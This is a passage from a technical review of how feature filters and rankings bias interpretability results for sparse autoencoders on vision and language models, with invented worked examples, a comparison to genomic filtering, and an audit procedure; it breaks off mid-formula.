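*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated features are but didn't filter on it. It used the usual density rule, removing features that fire on more than 10% of patches, which eliminated between 7 and 90 candidates per model.

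A study's choice of training data can also exclude one kind of feature. Vision transformers usually have a class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained SAEs on class tokens alone, so their features have no patch map and none of the measures above applies. They do use normalised entropy, but across the network's layers, to measure how narrowly a feature is confined to particular layers. Training only on patch tokens instead keeps features specific to the class token out of the dictionary.

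### Are diffuse features harder to understand?

The best evidence that they are comes from the human study by Colin and colleagues. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and collected 13,400 usable responses from 377 people. Participants studied the images that activated a feature most strongly, along with heatmaps, then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire on a new image or described it in their own words.

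Clicking scores, where 50 is chance, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary supervised model. Models with more concentrated features, by the Hoyer measure, did better. Across the six models, concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with how well people's descriptions matched the images.

These are correlations across six models, so they don't show that the diffuse features within each model were the hard ones. The models also differ in other ways that could matter, such as how they were trained. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, so they show which parts of the image a feature depends on. Those may not be the patches where it fires. If the result supports any filter, it supports one based on how widely the evidence is spread.

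### Activation in one place, evidence in another

Self-attention can cause a feature to fire far from the image content that triggers it. In each layer of a vision transformer, each patch's vector takes in information from all the other patches. After many layers, the vector at a patch of bare floor may contain information about a face in the opposite corner, so a feature that responds to the face can fire on the floor.

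Such a feature is *non-local*, meaning that it is active in one place but driven by evidence in another. A non-local feature need not be spatially diffuse, because its activation map may be compact. In that case, a diffuseness filter keeps the feature and the explainer describes the floor.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, look for the evidence by computing the feature's *effective receptive field* (ERF) in each image:

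$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

Here $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ is an attribution score, which estimates how much input patch $p$ contributed to the activation of feature $k$ on image $I$. AttnLRP computes this score by starting from the activation value and working backwards through the SAE's encoder and then the transformer. At each step, it divides the score among the inputs that produced it, including those that arrived through attention, until the whole score has been distributed over the image. This produces a second heatmap, which can look quite different from the activation map.

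They applied this to CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used image encoder, with a separate SAE for each layer, trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. One feature, which they call "Despair", activated most strongly on a patch of background floor. The ERF highlighted some spilled pills, and Han and colleagues report that the feature fires only when such pills appear with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but its ERF showed that it also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

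### Testing the receptive fields

An attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong, so Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They started with a blank image, put back patches of the original in order of importance according to either the ERF or the activation map, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster with the ERF ordering across the layers. AttnLRP also did better than integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. Even for features that fire on the thing they represent, the ERF helped a little.

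This test changes the input, so it is better evidence than the maps alone. It shows that the patches chosen by the ERF can produce much of the feature's activation, but not that they are necessary, since other patches might have done equally well. Removing the patches from the full image would test that. A mostly blank image is also unlike anything in the training data, so the encoder may process it unusually.

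Han and colleagues then counted non-local features by hand. In each layer, they examined the first 100 SAE features and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't match the ERF. There were few before layer 9, and all of them fired only on the class token. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% were non-local. Many of these represented abstract or composite things, such as a knight in armour or the number three.

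With 100 features, an observed 14% is compatible with a true share between about 9% and 22%. The sample also wasn't random, because it consisted of the first 100 features. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small group of features has to reconstruct the activations on its own. If features are numbered in nesting order, as they usually are, the first 100 are among the most general in the dictionary. General features may be non-local more often than specific ones, so the share in the whole dictionary could be lower. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and leave an automatic criterion to future work.

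The 14% also doesn't estimate how many features a diffuseness filter would remove. The paper introduces non-localised features as those whose strongest patches scatter across the image, but it counts features whose strongest patches disagree with the ERF. This count would miss a lighting feature that fires everywhere and depends on the whole image, and would include a feature with one sharp peak on the wrong patch, which is not scattered.

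### The 2026 revision

A year later, the same three researchers made more careful claims about the method, using the same encoder and the same kind of SAE (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*). They changed its name from "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored" Feature Explanation, described the evidence as attributional, and called the insertion test a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient. These changes are improvements because an attribution score depends on the rule that divides up the activation, and different rules give different maps.

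Their example of the "Three" feature, from layer 22, shows what the maps can add. Its strongest patches seem arbitrary, but the ERF highlights three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. An explainer given only the strongest patches would be unlikely to find the pattern.

The later paper also deals with class-token features, whose activations have no location in the image, so there is no strongest patch to show. One of these, named "Green Image", is easy to describe even though its evidence comes from green areas across the whole scene.

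To build a collection of examples for each layer, Kim and colleagues sampled one token from each image, giving a higher probability to tokens that contributed more to the model's output so that sky and grass wouldn't dominate. Unlike a rule based on background area, this keeps a background token if the model relies on it.

### What diffuse features can represent

Sometimes the model relies on the background. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. They then trained linear readouts for several tasks and measured each feature's contribution as its average activation multiplied by its alignment with the output.

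Fel and colleagues found that some of the important features for classification were what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire everywhere except on the target object, like the frame in the table above. They interpret these as learned negations, roughly "not the rabbit". To help identify a rabbit, such a feature has to depend on whether a rabbit is in the picture, so it is probably both diffuse and non-local.

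A mask-based explanation would almost certainly fail for such a feature. The mask hides the patches where the feature is off, so it hides the rabbit and leaves the grass. A diffuseness filter would avoid this wrong explanation but would also delete a feature that the classifier uses.

A density filter wouldn't catch a spatially diffuse feature that fires only on images of one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1% of the images. If the feature covers 80% of the patches in those images, it fires on about 0.08% of all patches. That is about three times the average for this SAE, in which 8 of 32,000 features are active per token, but far below the usual 10% cutoff for dense features.

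Gu and colleagues came across an Elsewhere feature in another model, DINOv3. When they traced one class-token feature back to the patch features that supported it, the Elsewhere feature ranked first. Their benchmark filter would have excluded it, since nearly all its activation falls on the background. (They didn't apply the filter in this part of the study.)

Other image-wide features fire on *register tokens*, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. Large vision transformers had been found to reuse a few uninformative background patches to store information about the whole image, and registers provide a separate place to store it. Fel and colleagues studied a DINOv2 model with four registers, 256 patch tokens and a class token. They found features specific to the registers that capture properties of the whole scene, such as illumination and motion blur. A pipeline that records only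 patch activations would record none for such a feature and discard it as dead.

In models without registers, some non-local features may also arise because the model stores a summary of the scene on a background patch. If that patch shows bare floor, for example, a feature that responds to the summary will fire there. It would be worth checking whether this happens with "Despair".

Nobody seems to have counted how many diffuse features belong to any of these groups, so the share that is noise is unknown.

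### Explaining a feature by steering

If a feature has no useful location, a researcher can use the steering method of Ferrando and colleagues, which switches the feature on at every position of a blank white image. This method doesn't use the feature's example images, so an animal that happens to appear in most of them can't end up in the explanation.

Steering revealed several features that a location filter might remove. One explanation described a blurred, out-of-focus background that gives a sense of depth, and another described converging lines that recede into the distance. Both features came from SigLIP, the encoder inside Gemma 3, although earlier work had reported such features as unique to DINOv2.

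Ferrando and colleagues tested each explanation by generating images from it and comparing them with random images. The explanation's score is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random one does, so chance is 0.5.

| Explanation method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
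| Top images with heatmaps, plus steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did clearly worse than top images but much better than control runs with random directions, so the explanations reflect the feature. They improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The best scores came from a hybrid that shows the explainer the top images while steering the feature.

The hybrid is less suitable for background features, though. Of the 300 InternVL3 features, it described an animal instead of the background for 117, compared with 125 for top images with heatmaps. Researchers trying to rescue diffuse features might do better to run plain steering and the top-image method separately and examine the features on which they disagree.

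Ferrando and colleagues don't report scores by how widely a feature fires, so we can't tell whether steering is better for diffuse features. There is reason to expect that it is, because steering adds a direction at every position, which is close to how a lighting feature behaves in a real image. A feature for eyes normally fires on a few patches, and the model has never seen an image with "eye" at every position.

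### Explaining a feature by reconstruction

Gu and colleagues turn the changed activations back into a picture, so that a person or a model can see the effect directly. For a patch feature with activation $z_{p,k}$ and decoder direction $w_k$, they change the activation vector $h_p$ at patch $p$ to

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and $\gamma = 4$ quadruples it. The edit applies only to the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four. On the 4-by-4 grid, this would be 4 patches for the block and 13 for the even map. The edited vectors pass through the rest of the encoder, and a separately trained decoder turns them into an image.

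The method is useful when several properties occur together. The images that most strongly activated one bird feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it might also have represented the tail's position or flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which showed that it represented the pale feathers.

The main test used pairs of images that the encoder represents as similar but that differ strongly in the feature's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose the image with the higher activation, so guessing would give 50%. These are the accuracies for DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs and on ImageNet:

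| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description only | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strongest and weakest images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Across four datasets and two encoders, adding reconstructions to the strongest and weakest images improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The weakest images helped more than the reconstructions, adding 6.7 points on the bird dataset, and they take almost no effort to collect. Written descriptions did worse than the images, which is a problem for any pipeline whose final output is a text label.

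The edits are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructed images back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A reconstruction can therefore show a change that has little to do with the feature.

Class-token features must be edited indirectly, because the decoder accepts only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues find the patch features that most influence the class-token feature, combine their directions and edit the patches along the combined direction. This worked better, with 87.0% of changes in the intended direction. For one feature, the edit gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. The procedure doesn't edit register tokens, so it doesn't cover the illumination and blur features found there.

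The accuracies in the table don't show whether the method works for diffuse patch features, because the benchmark excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background. The method looks promising for diffuse features, since a change in lighting or colour should be easy to see in a reconstructed image.

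## How a filter changes the reported result

Interpretability studies usually summarize their results with one number, such as the mean explanation score or the share of features found to be interpretable. If a filter removes features that would have scored lower than the rest, this number rises even though the SAE, explainer and scorer are unchanged.

### How far a filter moves the average

Let $s_j$ be the explanation score of feature $j$, and let $r_j$ be 1 if the feature passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. A bar denotes an average over all $n$ features, so $\bar r = p$ is the share retained. The mean score of the retained set is

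$$\bar s_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\sum_j r_j s_j}{\sum_j r_j} = \frac{\overline{rs}}{p}$$

The covariance of score and retention is $\text{Cov}(s,r) = \overline{rs} - p\,\bar s$. Solving this for $\overline{rs}$ and substituting gives

$$\bar s_{\text{kept}} - \bar s = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,r)}{p}$$

The filter therefore leaves the average unchanged only if retention is uncorrelated with the score. The full mean is also a mixture of the retained mean and the mean of the removed features, $\bar s_{\text{out}}$, which leads to a form that is easier to use:

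$$\bar s_{\text{kept}} - \bar s = (1-p)\,(\bar s_{\text{kept}} - \bar s_{\text{out}})$$

Filtering changes the average score by the share of features removed times the gap between the average scores of the kept and removed features. If the kept features score 0.2 higher on average, removing 10% of features raises the reported average by 0.02, and removing 60% raises it by 0.12.

A filter that doesn't distort the average can still make the list of features much worse by removing ones worth keeping, as a minimum-frequency threshold would in the chest X-ray SAE of Bouzid and colleagues.

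Calculating the shift requires scores for the removed features, which most studies don't have. Without them, a reader can only work out limits on the mean over all live features. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a study keeps a fraction $p$ of its live features, that mean must lie between $p\,\bar s_{\text{kept}}$ (every removed feature scores 0) and $p\,\bar s_{\text{kept}} + (1-p)$ (every removed feature scores 1). For example, if a study keeps 40% of its live features and their mean score is 0.75, the mean over all live features is between 0.30 and 0.90.

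### One dictionary, four percentages

An invented dictionary of 10,000 features shows how far apart the possible results can be. Its percentages are not estimates for any real SAE.

| Group | Features | Interpretable | Mean firing frequency | Active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 4,000 | 1,600 (40%) | 0.00001 | 0.04 |
| Dense | 200 | 50 (25%) | 0.3 | 60 |
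| Others | 2,800 | 2,100 (75%) | 0.003 | 8.4 |

A study that removes dead, rare and dense features would report that 75% of its features are interpretable. Among the 7,000 live features, 3,750 are interpretable, or 54%. Among all 10,000, the share is 38%. If each feature counts in proportion to how often it fires, and interpretable features fire as often as the others in their group, the share is

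$$\frac{1{,}600 \times 0.00001 + 50 \times 0.3 + 2{,}100 \times 0.003}{0.04 + 60 + 8.4} = \frac{21.3}{68.4} \approx 31\%$$

All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

- **75%** is the chance that a feature is interpretable if a reader picks it from the published explanations.
- **54%** is the same chance for a feature picked from everything that fires on the corpus.
- **38%** is the share of the trained dictionary that ended up as interpretable features.
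- **31%** is the chance that a feature makes sense if someone picks one firing at random from the whole corpus and looks up the feature behind it.

The first figure matters to someone deciding whether to browse the explanations, the third to someone deciding whether to train a bigger dictionary, and the last to someone who wants to tell what a model is doing on ordinary text.

The effect of each filter also depends on how the features count:

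| Features included | Number | Interpretable, equal weights | Interpretable, weighted by firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 37.5% | 31.1% |
| Live | 7,000 | 53.6% | 31.1% |
| Live, without rare | 3,000 | 71.7% | 31.1% |
| Live, without dense | 6,800 | 54.4% | 74.8% |
| Live, without rare or dense | 2,800 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

When every feature counts equally, removing the rare features raises the reported result by 18 percentage points, and removing the dense ones raises it by less than one. When features are weighted by how often they fire, removing the rare features has no effect, and removing the dense ones adds 44 points. About 60 of the 68 features active on an average token are dense. The features that remain after filtering make up 28% of the dictionary but account for only 12% of its firings.

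### The argument for weighting by frequency

Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers report an average weighted by how often each feature fires, alongside the usual equal-weight average. We want the features that are active on ordinary text to be interpretable, and an uninterpretable feature that fires on a third of all tokens is a problem far more often than one that fires once in a million tokens. An equal-weight average counts removing either one as the same improvement.

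They support this with an extreme case, an SAE in which most features each detect one *bigram* (a particular pair of consecutive tokens) and a small remainder reconstructs the whole activation vector with no sparsity. If it has 96,000 bigram features and 4,000 uninterpretable ones that fire on every token, 96% of its features are interpretable when all are weighted equally. But at most one bigram feature is active on any token, alongside all 4,000 uninterpretable ones, so the weighted share is below 0.03%. This SAE would be useless for understanding the model, yet it would rank near the top by the equal-weight average.

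The weighted average follows the same identity as a filter, with frequency in place of the retention indicator:

$$\bar s_{\text{weighted}} - \bar s = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,f)}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

A filter is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. In the SAEs of Smith and colleagues, scores fell as frequency rose, so the covariance between weight and score should be negative and the weighted average should be lower than the unweighted one.

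The choice of weights affected what Smith and colleagues could conclude about their new sparsity penalty. They compared several SAE designs by having a language model estimate each feature's peak activation in each passage. With equal weights, Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher and the JumpReLU variants slightly lower, without a clear pattern. With frequency weights, nearly all designs scored lower as L0 rose, but the SAEs trained with the new penalty began to improve again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this improvement and didn't investigate it further.

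Their earlier work sampled features uniformly after removing those that fired too rarely to provide enough data. A weighted average makes that cutoff nearly irrelevant, because features below it have almost no weight. This is a drawback when rare features are the ones that matter, as when an auditor is looking for unusual behaviour. In the invented dictionary, the 4,000 rare features together have 0.06% of the weight, so the weighted score would barely change if all of them were nonsense.

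The weighted score also depends mostly on just 200 dense features, which have 88% of the weight. If a better method for explaining dense features raised their interpretable share from 25% to 50%, the weighted score would rise from 31% to 53%. Standard explainers describe dense features badly, so a low weighted score may be due as much to the explainer as to the SAE.

Sampling makes this worse, because a random sample of 1,000 live features from the invented dictionary would include only about 29 dense ones, and a weighted estimate from it would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Drawing features in proportion to their frequency would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

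Each feature's weight also depends on the text. When Smith and colleagues compared SAEs finetuned on conversations, they gave more weight to features that fire often in chat data. That suits an SAE for a chat model, but the same SAE could get a different score on web text. They found one of these comparisons hard to interpret because the scores depended heavily on the dataset.

### Rankings are filters too

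Many studies rank the features by some statistic and explain only the top 100 or 200, without stating a threshold for interpretability work. This removes all the other features.

Suppose a researcher ranks the features in the invented dictionary by mean activation over all positions, including those where the feature is off. A feature's mean over all positions equals its firing frequency times its mean activation when active. If all features have the same mean activation when active, the top 200 are the 200 dense features, of which 25% are interpretable. Another researcher who removes dense and rare features would report 75% for the same SAE.

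A short list is also more sensitive to bias than a long one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and retention, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the covariance identity becomes

$$\bar s_{\text{kept}} - \bar s = \rho\,\sigma_s\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Few people would notice a correlation of 0.05 in a scatter plot. With that correlation and a standard deviation of 0.2, a filter that keeps 90% of features shifts the mean by 0.003, while one that keeps 200 of 12,288 shifts it by 0.08.

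#### The top 200 of a vision SAE

In their study of vision SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues averaged each feature's patch activations within the cells of a 4-by-4 grid, which matched the grid of their image captions. They dropped features that were not active in more than 320 cells across the dataset, then kept the 200 with the highest mean activation over all images, or 1.6% of the dictionary.

The minimum of 320 cells is lenient, since it is only 0.35% of the 92,704 cells in the bird dataset's 5,794 images. A feature at the minimum would have to fire about 145 times as strongly as one active in half the cells to reach the same mean activation. The ranking therefore mostly determines which features are selected, and it favours those that fire often and strongly. A dense-feature cutoff does the reverse, removing the most frequent features first.

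The purpose of the study was to find out whether the usual measures of SAE quality agree with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, combining three designs, three image encoders and three datasets. They compared the mean explanation score with six other metrics:

- reconstruction quality
- the share of features active at each position
- how far feature directions lie from any real activation
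- the similarity of the two most similar directions in the dictionary
- the share of feature pairs that ever fire on the same image
- how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another

Only three pairs of metrics correlated more strongly than ±0.6, and two of these correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The explanation score did not correlate strongly with any other metric. All 27 SAEs reconstructed their input well, yet their mean explanation scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics is enough to verify that a vision SAE is interpretable.

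That conclusion is plausible, but some of the missing correlation may arise because the metrics cover different features. The explanation score covers only the 200 selected features, while several of the other metrics cover all 12,288. The similarity metric is a maximum, so a single near-duplicate pair can determine its value even if neither feature was explained. Computing the other metrics on the same 200 features, or explaining a random sample, could test this.

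The scores also don't show how interpretable the other 12,088 features are. Features with a high mean activation could be easier to explain than average, because they provide many examples, or harder, because they are unspecific. Chiaburu and colleagues note that the terms in their explanations are mostly generic, and suggest that captioning may lose detail. Selecting the features that fire most could also make the terms generic.

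Their human study has a similar limit. With 16 usable participants, it found a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's scores and people's across 14 images (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). The images came from two features, both among the most strongly activating in their SAE. These features responded to branches and water, which are background in photographs of birds. The benchmark of Gu and colleagues excludes features that fire mainly outside the labelled object, so it would almost certainly have removed both.

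#### Features that drop out after the ranking

More features dropped out during scoring. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is undefined if both are zero on every test patch. Chiaburu and colleagues left such features out of the average. This excluded fewer than ten of the 200 features in most configurations, but 36 in one.

The losses were much larger for the raw dimensions of the image encoder DINOv2, which were put through the same procedure as a comparison with the SAE. At an early layer, 181 dimensions dropped out. If 200 were tested, the reported mean of 0.297 covers only 19 dimensions. Counting the missing ones as failures would lower the mean to 0.03, and counting them as successes (the model did correctly predict zero) would raise it to 0.93. The SAE scored 0.299 at this layer, so we can't tell which representation is more interpretable there.

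At the final layer, where only two dimensions dropped out, the SAE scored higher, at 0.349 to the encoder's 0.276. Even this comparison is not fully matched, because the top 200 make up more than half of the encoder's 384 dimensions but only 1.6% of the SAE's features. The ranking could help or hurt the SAE, depending on whether strong features are easier or harder to explain.

#### Ranking by the strongest activations

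Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged over far fewer patches. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a model that recognises 70 families of aircraft, ranked each feature by its mean activation over the 50 test patches where it was strongest, and kept the top 100 for inspection.

The test set has about 49,000 patches, so 50 patches are about 0.1% of it. Once a feature fires on 50 patches, further firings can raise its score only by replacing weaker ones in the top 50. A feature that fires on 0.2% of patches with an activation of 10 has a mean of 0.02 over all patches, while one that fires on 30% with an activation of 1 has a mean of 0.3. The method of Chiaburu and colleagues therefore ranks the more frequent feature first. Sharma's method gives means of 10 and 1, which reverses the order.

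This gives specific features a better chance of being selected. Of the eight features that Sharma selected for closer study, three had all 50 of their strongest patches on a single aircraft family (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8). A feature like this is inactive on most images, so ranking by overall mean would put it at a disadvantage. Both methods also assume that activation values are comparable between features. This holds only if the decoder directions have the same length, because doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

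Whether such a selection is a problem depends on the claim. Sharma found that blurring the region around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region. This shows that the model relies on some of the regions where these features fire. One example is enough to support a claim that such features exist, however a researcher found it. But the eight features were chosen because they looked interpretable, and Sharma acknowledges that they may not represent the dictionary, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 8,192 features is like them.

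### Comparing SAEs that lose different shares

A comparison of two SAEs can be unfair even if both go through the same filter. The filter can shift their reported results by different amounts, because the SAEs can differ in the share of features removed and in how those features would have scored.

Take two more invented SAEs, each with 10,000 live features, and a filter that removes the rare ones:

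| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Common features | 8,000, of which 70% interpretable | 3,000, of which 80% interpretable |
| Rare features | 2,000, of which 50% interpretable | 7,000, of which 50% interpretable |
| Interpretable share after filtering | 70% | 80% |
| Interpretable share of live features | 66% | 59% |
| Interpretable features that pass the filter | 5,600 | 2,400 |

After filtering, SAE B's share of interpretable features is ten points higher than SAE A's. But SAE A has the higher share among live features, and its filtered dictionary contains more than twice as many interpretable features as SAE B's.

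The share of features removed does vary this much in practice. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, removing dead features would leave less than a third of the ReLU dictionary to compare with nearly all of the TopK one. In the protein model ESM3, the dead share falls steeply from early to later layers, so a graph of interpretability by layer would cover a small part of the dictionary in early layers and most of it in later ones. If the score rose with depth, the model might have clearer concepts in later layers, or the filter might be removing different kinds of features at different depths.

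The same issue affects comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that interpretability scores generally rose with size. With an L0 of 80, the average feature fires about 39,000 times in their 2 million tokens in the smallest dictionary and about 2,400 times in the largest. A given feature in the largest dictionary is therefore more likely to never fire and be excluded from scoring. The effect may be small because they initialised the encoder and decoder to match, which they found important for avoiding dead features. Ruling it out would require the share of dead features alongside each score.

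Small effects still matter because the differences between SAE designs are also small. Karvonen and colleagues point out that designs are often hard to tell apart using automated interpretability. If two designs' scores differ by one or two points, a filter that shifts one score by three can reverse their order.

Even when a filter keeps the same number of features from every SAE, it can select different kinds of features from each. Chiaburu and colleagues kept the 200 most active features from each of their 27 SAEs, which all had the same dictionary size, so the filter removed the same share from each. But the average feature fires on half of all patches in their ReLU SAEs and on 0.8% in their matching-pursuit SAEs. The 200 kept features are probably near-constant in the ReLU SAEs and much more selective in the matching-pursuit SAEs. Averaged over the nine SAEs of each design, the explanation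 scores were 0.26 for ReLU, 0.08 for TopK and 0.35 for matching pursuit. These scores are for the most active features, and the order could be different for typical features.

### What genomics can and can't justify

Geneticists faced a similar question years earlier. A typical experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of patients and tests each gene for a difference. If none of 10,000 genes differed, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 500 false discoveries. Researchers correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they run more tests, which causes them to miss real differences. Removing unpromising genes before testing makes the correction less severe, but it could also be a way of cheating.

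Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, worked out when it is legitimate to filter genes before testing them. The main condition is that, for genes with no real difference, the filter statistic is independent of the test statistic, so that passing the filter doesn't make a false positive more likely. The remaining test statistics must also still satisfy the assumptions of the multiple-testing correction. If both conditions hold, researchers can analyse the remaining genes as if they had never filtered.

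One combination that meets the main condition is to filter genes by their overall variance across all patients, regardless of group, and then compare the groups with an ordinary t-test. For normally distributed data, the overall variance and the t-statistic are independent when there is no real difference between the groups. In a leukaemia dataset with 12,625 genes and 79 patients, this filter increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%.

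A filter that ignores the group labels can still bias the test. Suppose a researcher sorts the patients into two clusters without looking at the labels, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes differ strongly between the real groups, the clusters will reproduce those groups, and the filter will select genes by the same difference that the test measures. Bourgon and colleagues also show that the variance filter fails with a popular modified t-test, which estimates each gene's noise partly from all the other genes. The filter removes the genes with the least noise and so distorts that estimate. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states that the correction is biased unless the filter removes genes without a real difference equally across the whole range of p-values.

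The practice resembles removing rare features. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing gene activity from sequencing counts, recommends excluding genes with very low counts before the correction, because random variation in such small counts would hide any real difference. Similarly, a feature with four examples can't provide strong evidence for its explanation. Excluding a gene or feature for this reason doesn't show that there was nothing to find.

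The genomic result could apply directly to automated interpretability if studies tested whether each explanation predicts a feature's firing better than chance. Filtering on firing frequency would then preserve error control as long as a useless explanation is equally likely to pass the test at any frequency. A correct p-value meets this condition because it accounts for the number of examples. With a fixed score threshold, a useless explanation is more likely to pass by chance when the feature has few examples.

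An independent filter can't repair a test that was already invalid, and correct p-values are harder to obtain than they look. Chiaburu and colleagues report the share of features whose correlation has a p-value below 0.05, which ranges from 36% to 81%. In one example, a correlation of 0.76 has a p-value of about $10^{-31}$. A value that small requires around 160 independent data points, which is the number of patches in the ten test images. Patches from the same image resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. In one SAE, 43% of features passed the 0.05 level although the median correlation was almost exactly zero. Some of those features probably had negative correlations, which means the explanation predicted the opposite of what the feature did.

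A valid independent filter controls false discoveries among the genes it keeps, but it doesn't make those genes representative of the full set. A removed gene can't become a false discovery because nobody claims anything about it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 genes (5%) really differ between the groups, and a good filter keeps 5,000 genes, including 450 of the 500. Now 9% of the retained genes differ.

Bourgon and colleagues want the filter to be correlated with the test statistic among genes that do differ, because otherwise it would discard real differences as readily as anything else. By the covariance identity, that correlation also moves the average over the retained genes away from the average over all genes. As a control, they removed half the genes at random. The remaining half was representative of the whole, and the number of discoveries fell by about half.

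## Choosing, auditing and reporting a filter

The genomic results can justify leaving features out of a test, but a researcher who wants to describe the whole dictionary has to explain some of the removed features too. This is usually cheap. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, explaining 4,000 features and scoring them by detection would cost about $24.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and the features it covers, including what counts as interpretable. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, 17 of 141 features passed because the judge found the intruder at least half the time. The released code also stores a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above chance, which 61 features meet. The same features are therefore 12% or 43% interpretable.
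2. Record the firing frequency, mean activation when active, maximum activation and number of distinct contexts for every feature, plus a measure of spread for images. Save the corpus, activation cutoff and unit with them.
3. Fix the filter's cutoffs before seeing any explanation scores. The Boltz-1 researchers found that a very simple statistic, the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common amino acid, would have selected 25 features and caught 14 of the 17 that passed. But they thought of it after noticing that it tracked the judge's accuracy on the same 141 features, so they call the comparison exploratory. A fresh sample would have to confirm it.
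4. Give each feature a label (dead, rare, dense, diffuse or retained) instead of deleting it. These groups are the strata of the audit. An image feature can be both dense and diffuse, so the rules need a fixed order that puts each feature in one stratum.
5. Explain the retained set, or a random sample if it is too large.
6. Explain a random sample from each removed stratum with the same explainer and scorer. Rare features may need more text first, and dense or diffuse ones may need the special methods described earlier. For dead features, count firings again on other data.
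7. Repeat the count with looser and tighter cutoffs and on a second corpus, and see which features change stratum.
8. Publish the number of features in each stratum, the number explained and the number that turned out to be interpretable.

### How many removed features to explain

Suppose a researcher explains 60 randomly chosen features from a removed stratum and finds none interpretable. The 95% upper bound on the interpretable share $p$ of the stratum follows from the same calculation as the bound for features that never fire:

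$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If none of the 60 sampled features is interpretable, a stratum of 4,000 could still contain about 200 interpretable ones. With none in a sample of 20, it could contain about 560, and with none in a sample of 300, about 40. If three of the 60 are interpretable, the best estimate is 200, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 560.

These bounds assume that the test passes every interpretable feature. If it passes only half of them, the 4.9% becomes 9.7%, or about 390 features. A test can also fail completely, as the judge in the Boltz-1 study did when its answers were limited to 16 tokens. Its accuracy on 20 amino-acid controls with known answers was 17%, slightly worse than guessing, and rose to 97% with 512 tokens. An audit with the 16-token version would have found almost nothing in any stratum, so it makes sense to try the test on features with known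 meanings first.

Useless explanations can also pass by chance. To measure how often, one can score each feature with an explanation written for a different feature, much as Paulo and colleagues include random explanations for comparison. If 5% of these pass, a stratum with no interpretable features would produce about three passes in 60 on average.

Finding a particular feature takes a much larger sample than estimating a share. If a stratum of $K$ features contains $q$ that matter, a random sample of $m$ misses all of them with a probability of roughly

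$$\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right)^{q}$$

A researcher would have to explain about 1,040 of 4,000 features to have a 95% chance of including at least one of ten such features, or 3,800 if there were only one.

### Combining the strata

Let $K_h$ be the number of features in stratum $h$, $m_h$ the number explained, and $\hat p_h$ the share of those that are interpretable. With $K$ features in all strata together, the estimated share for the whole population and its standard error are

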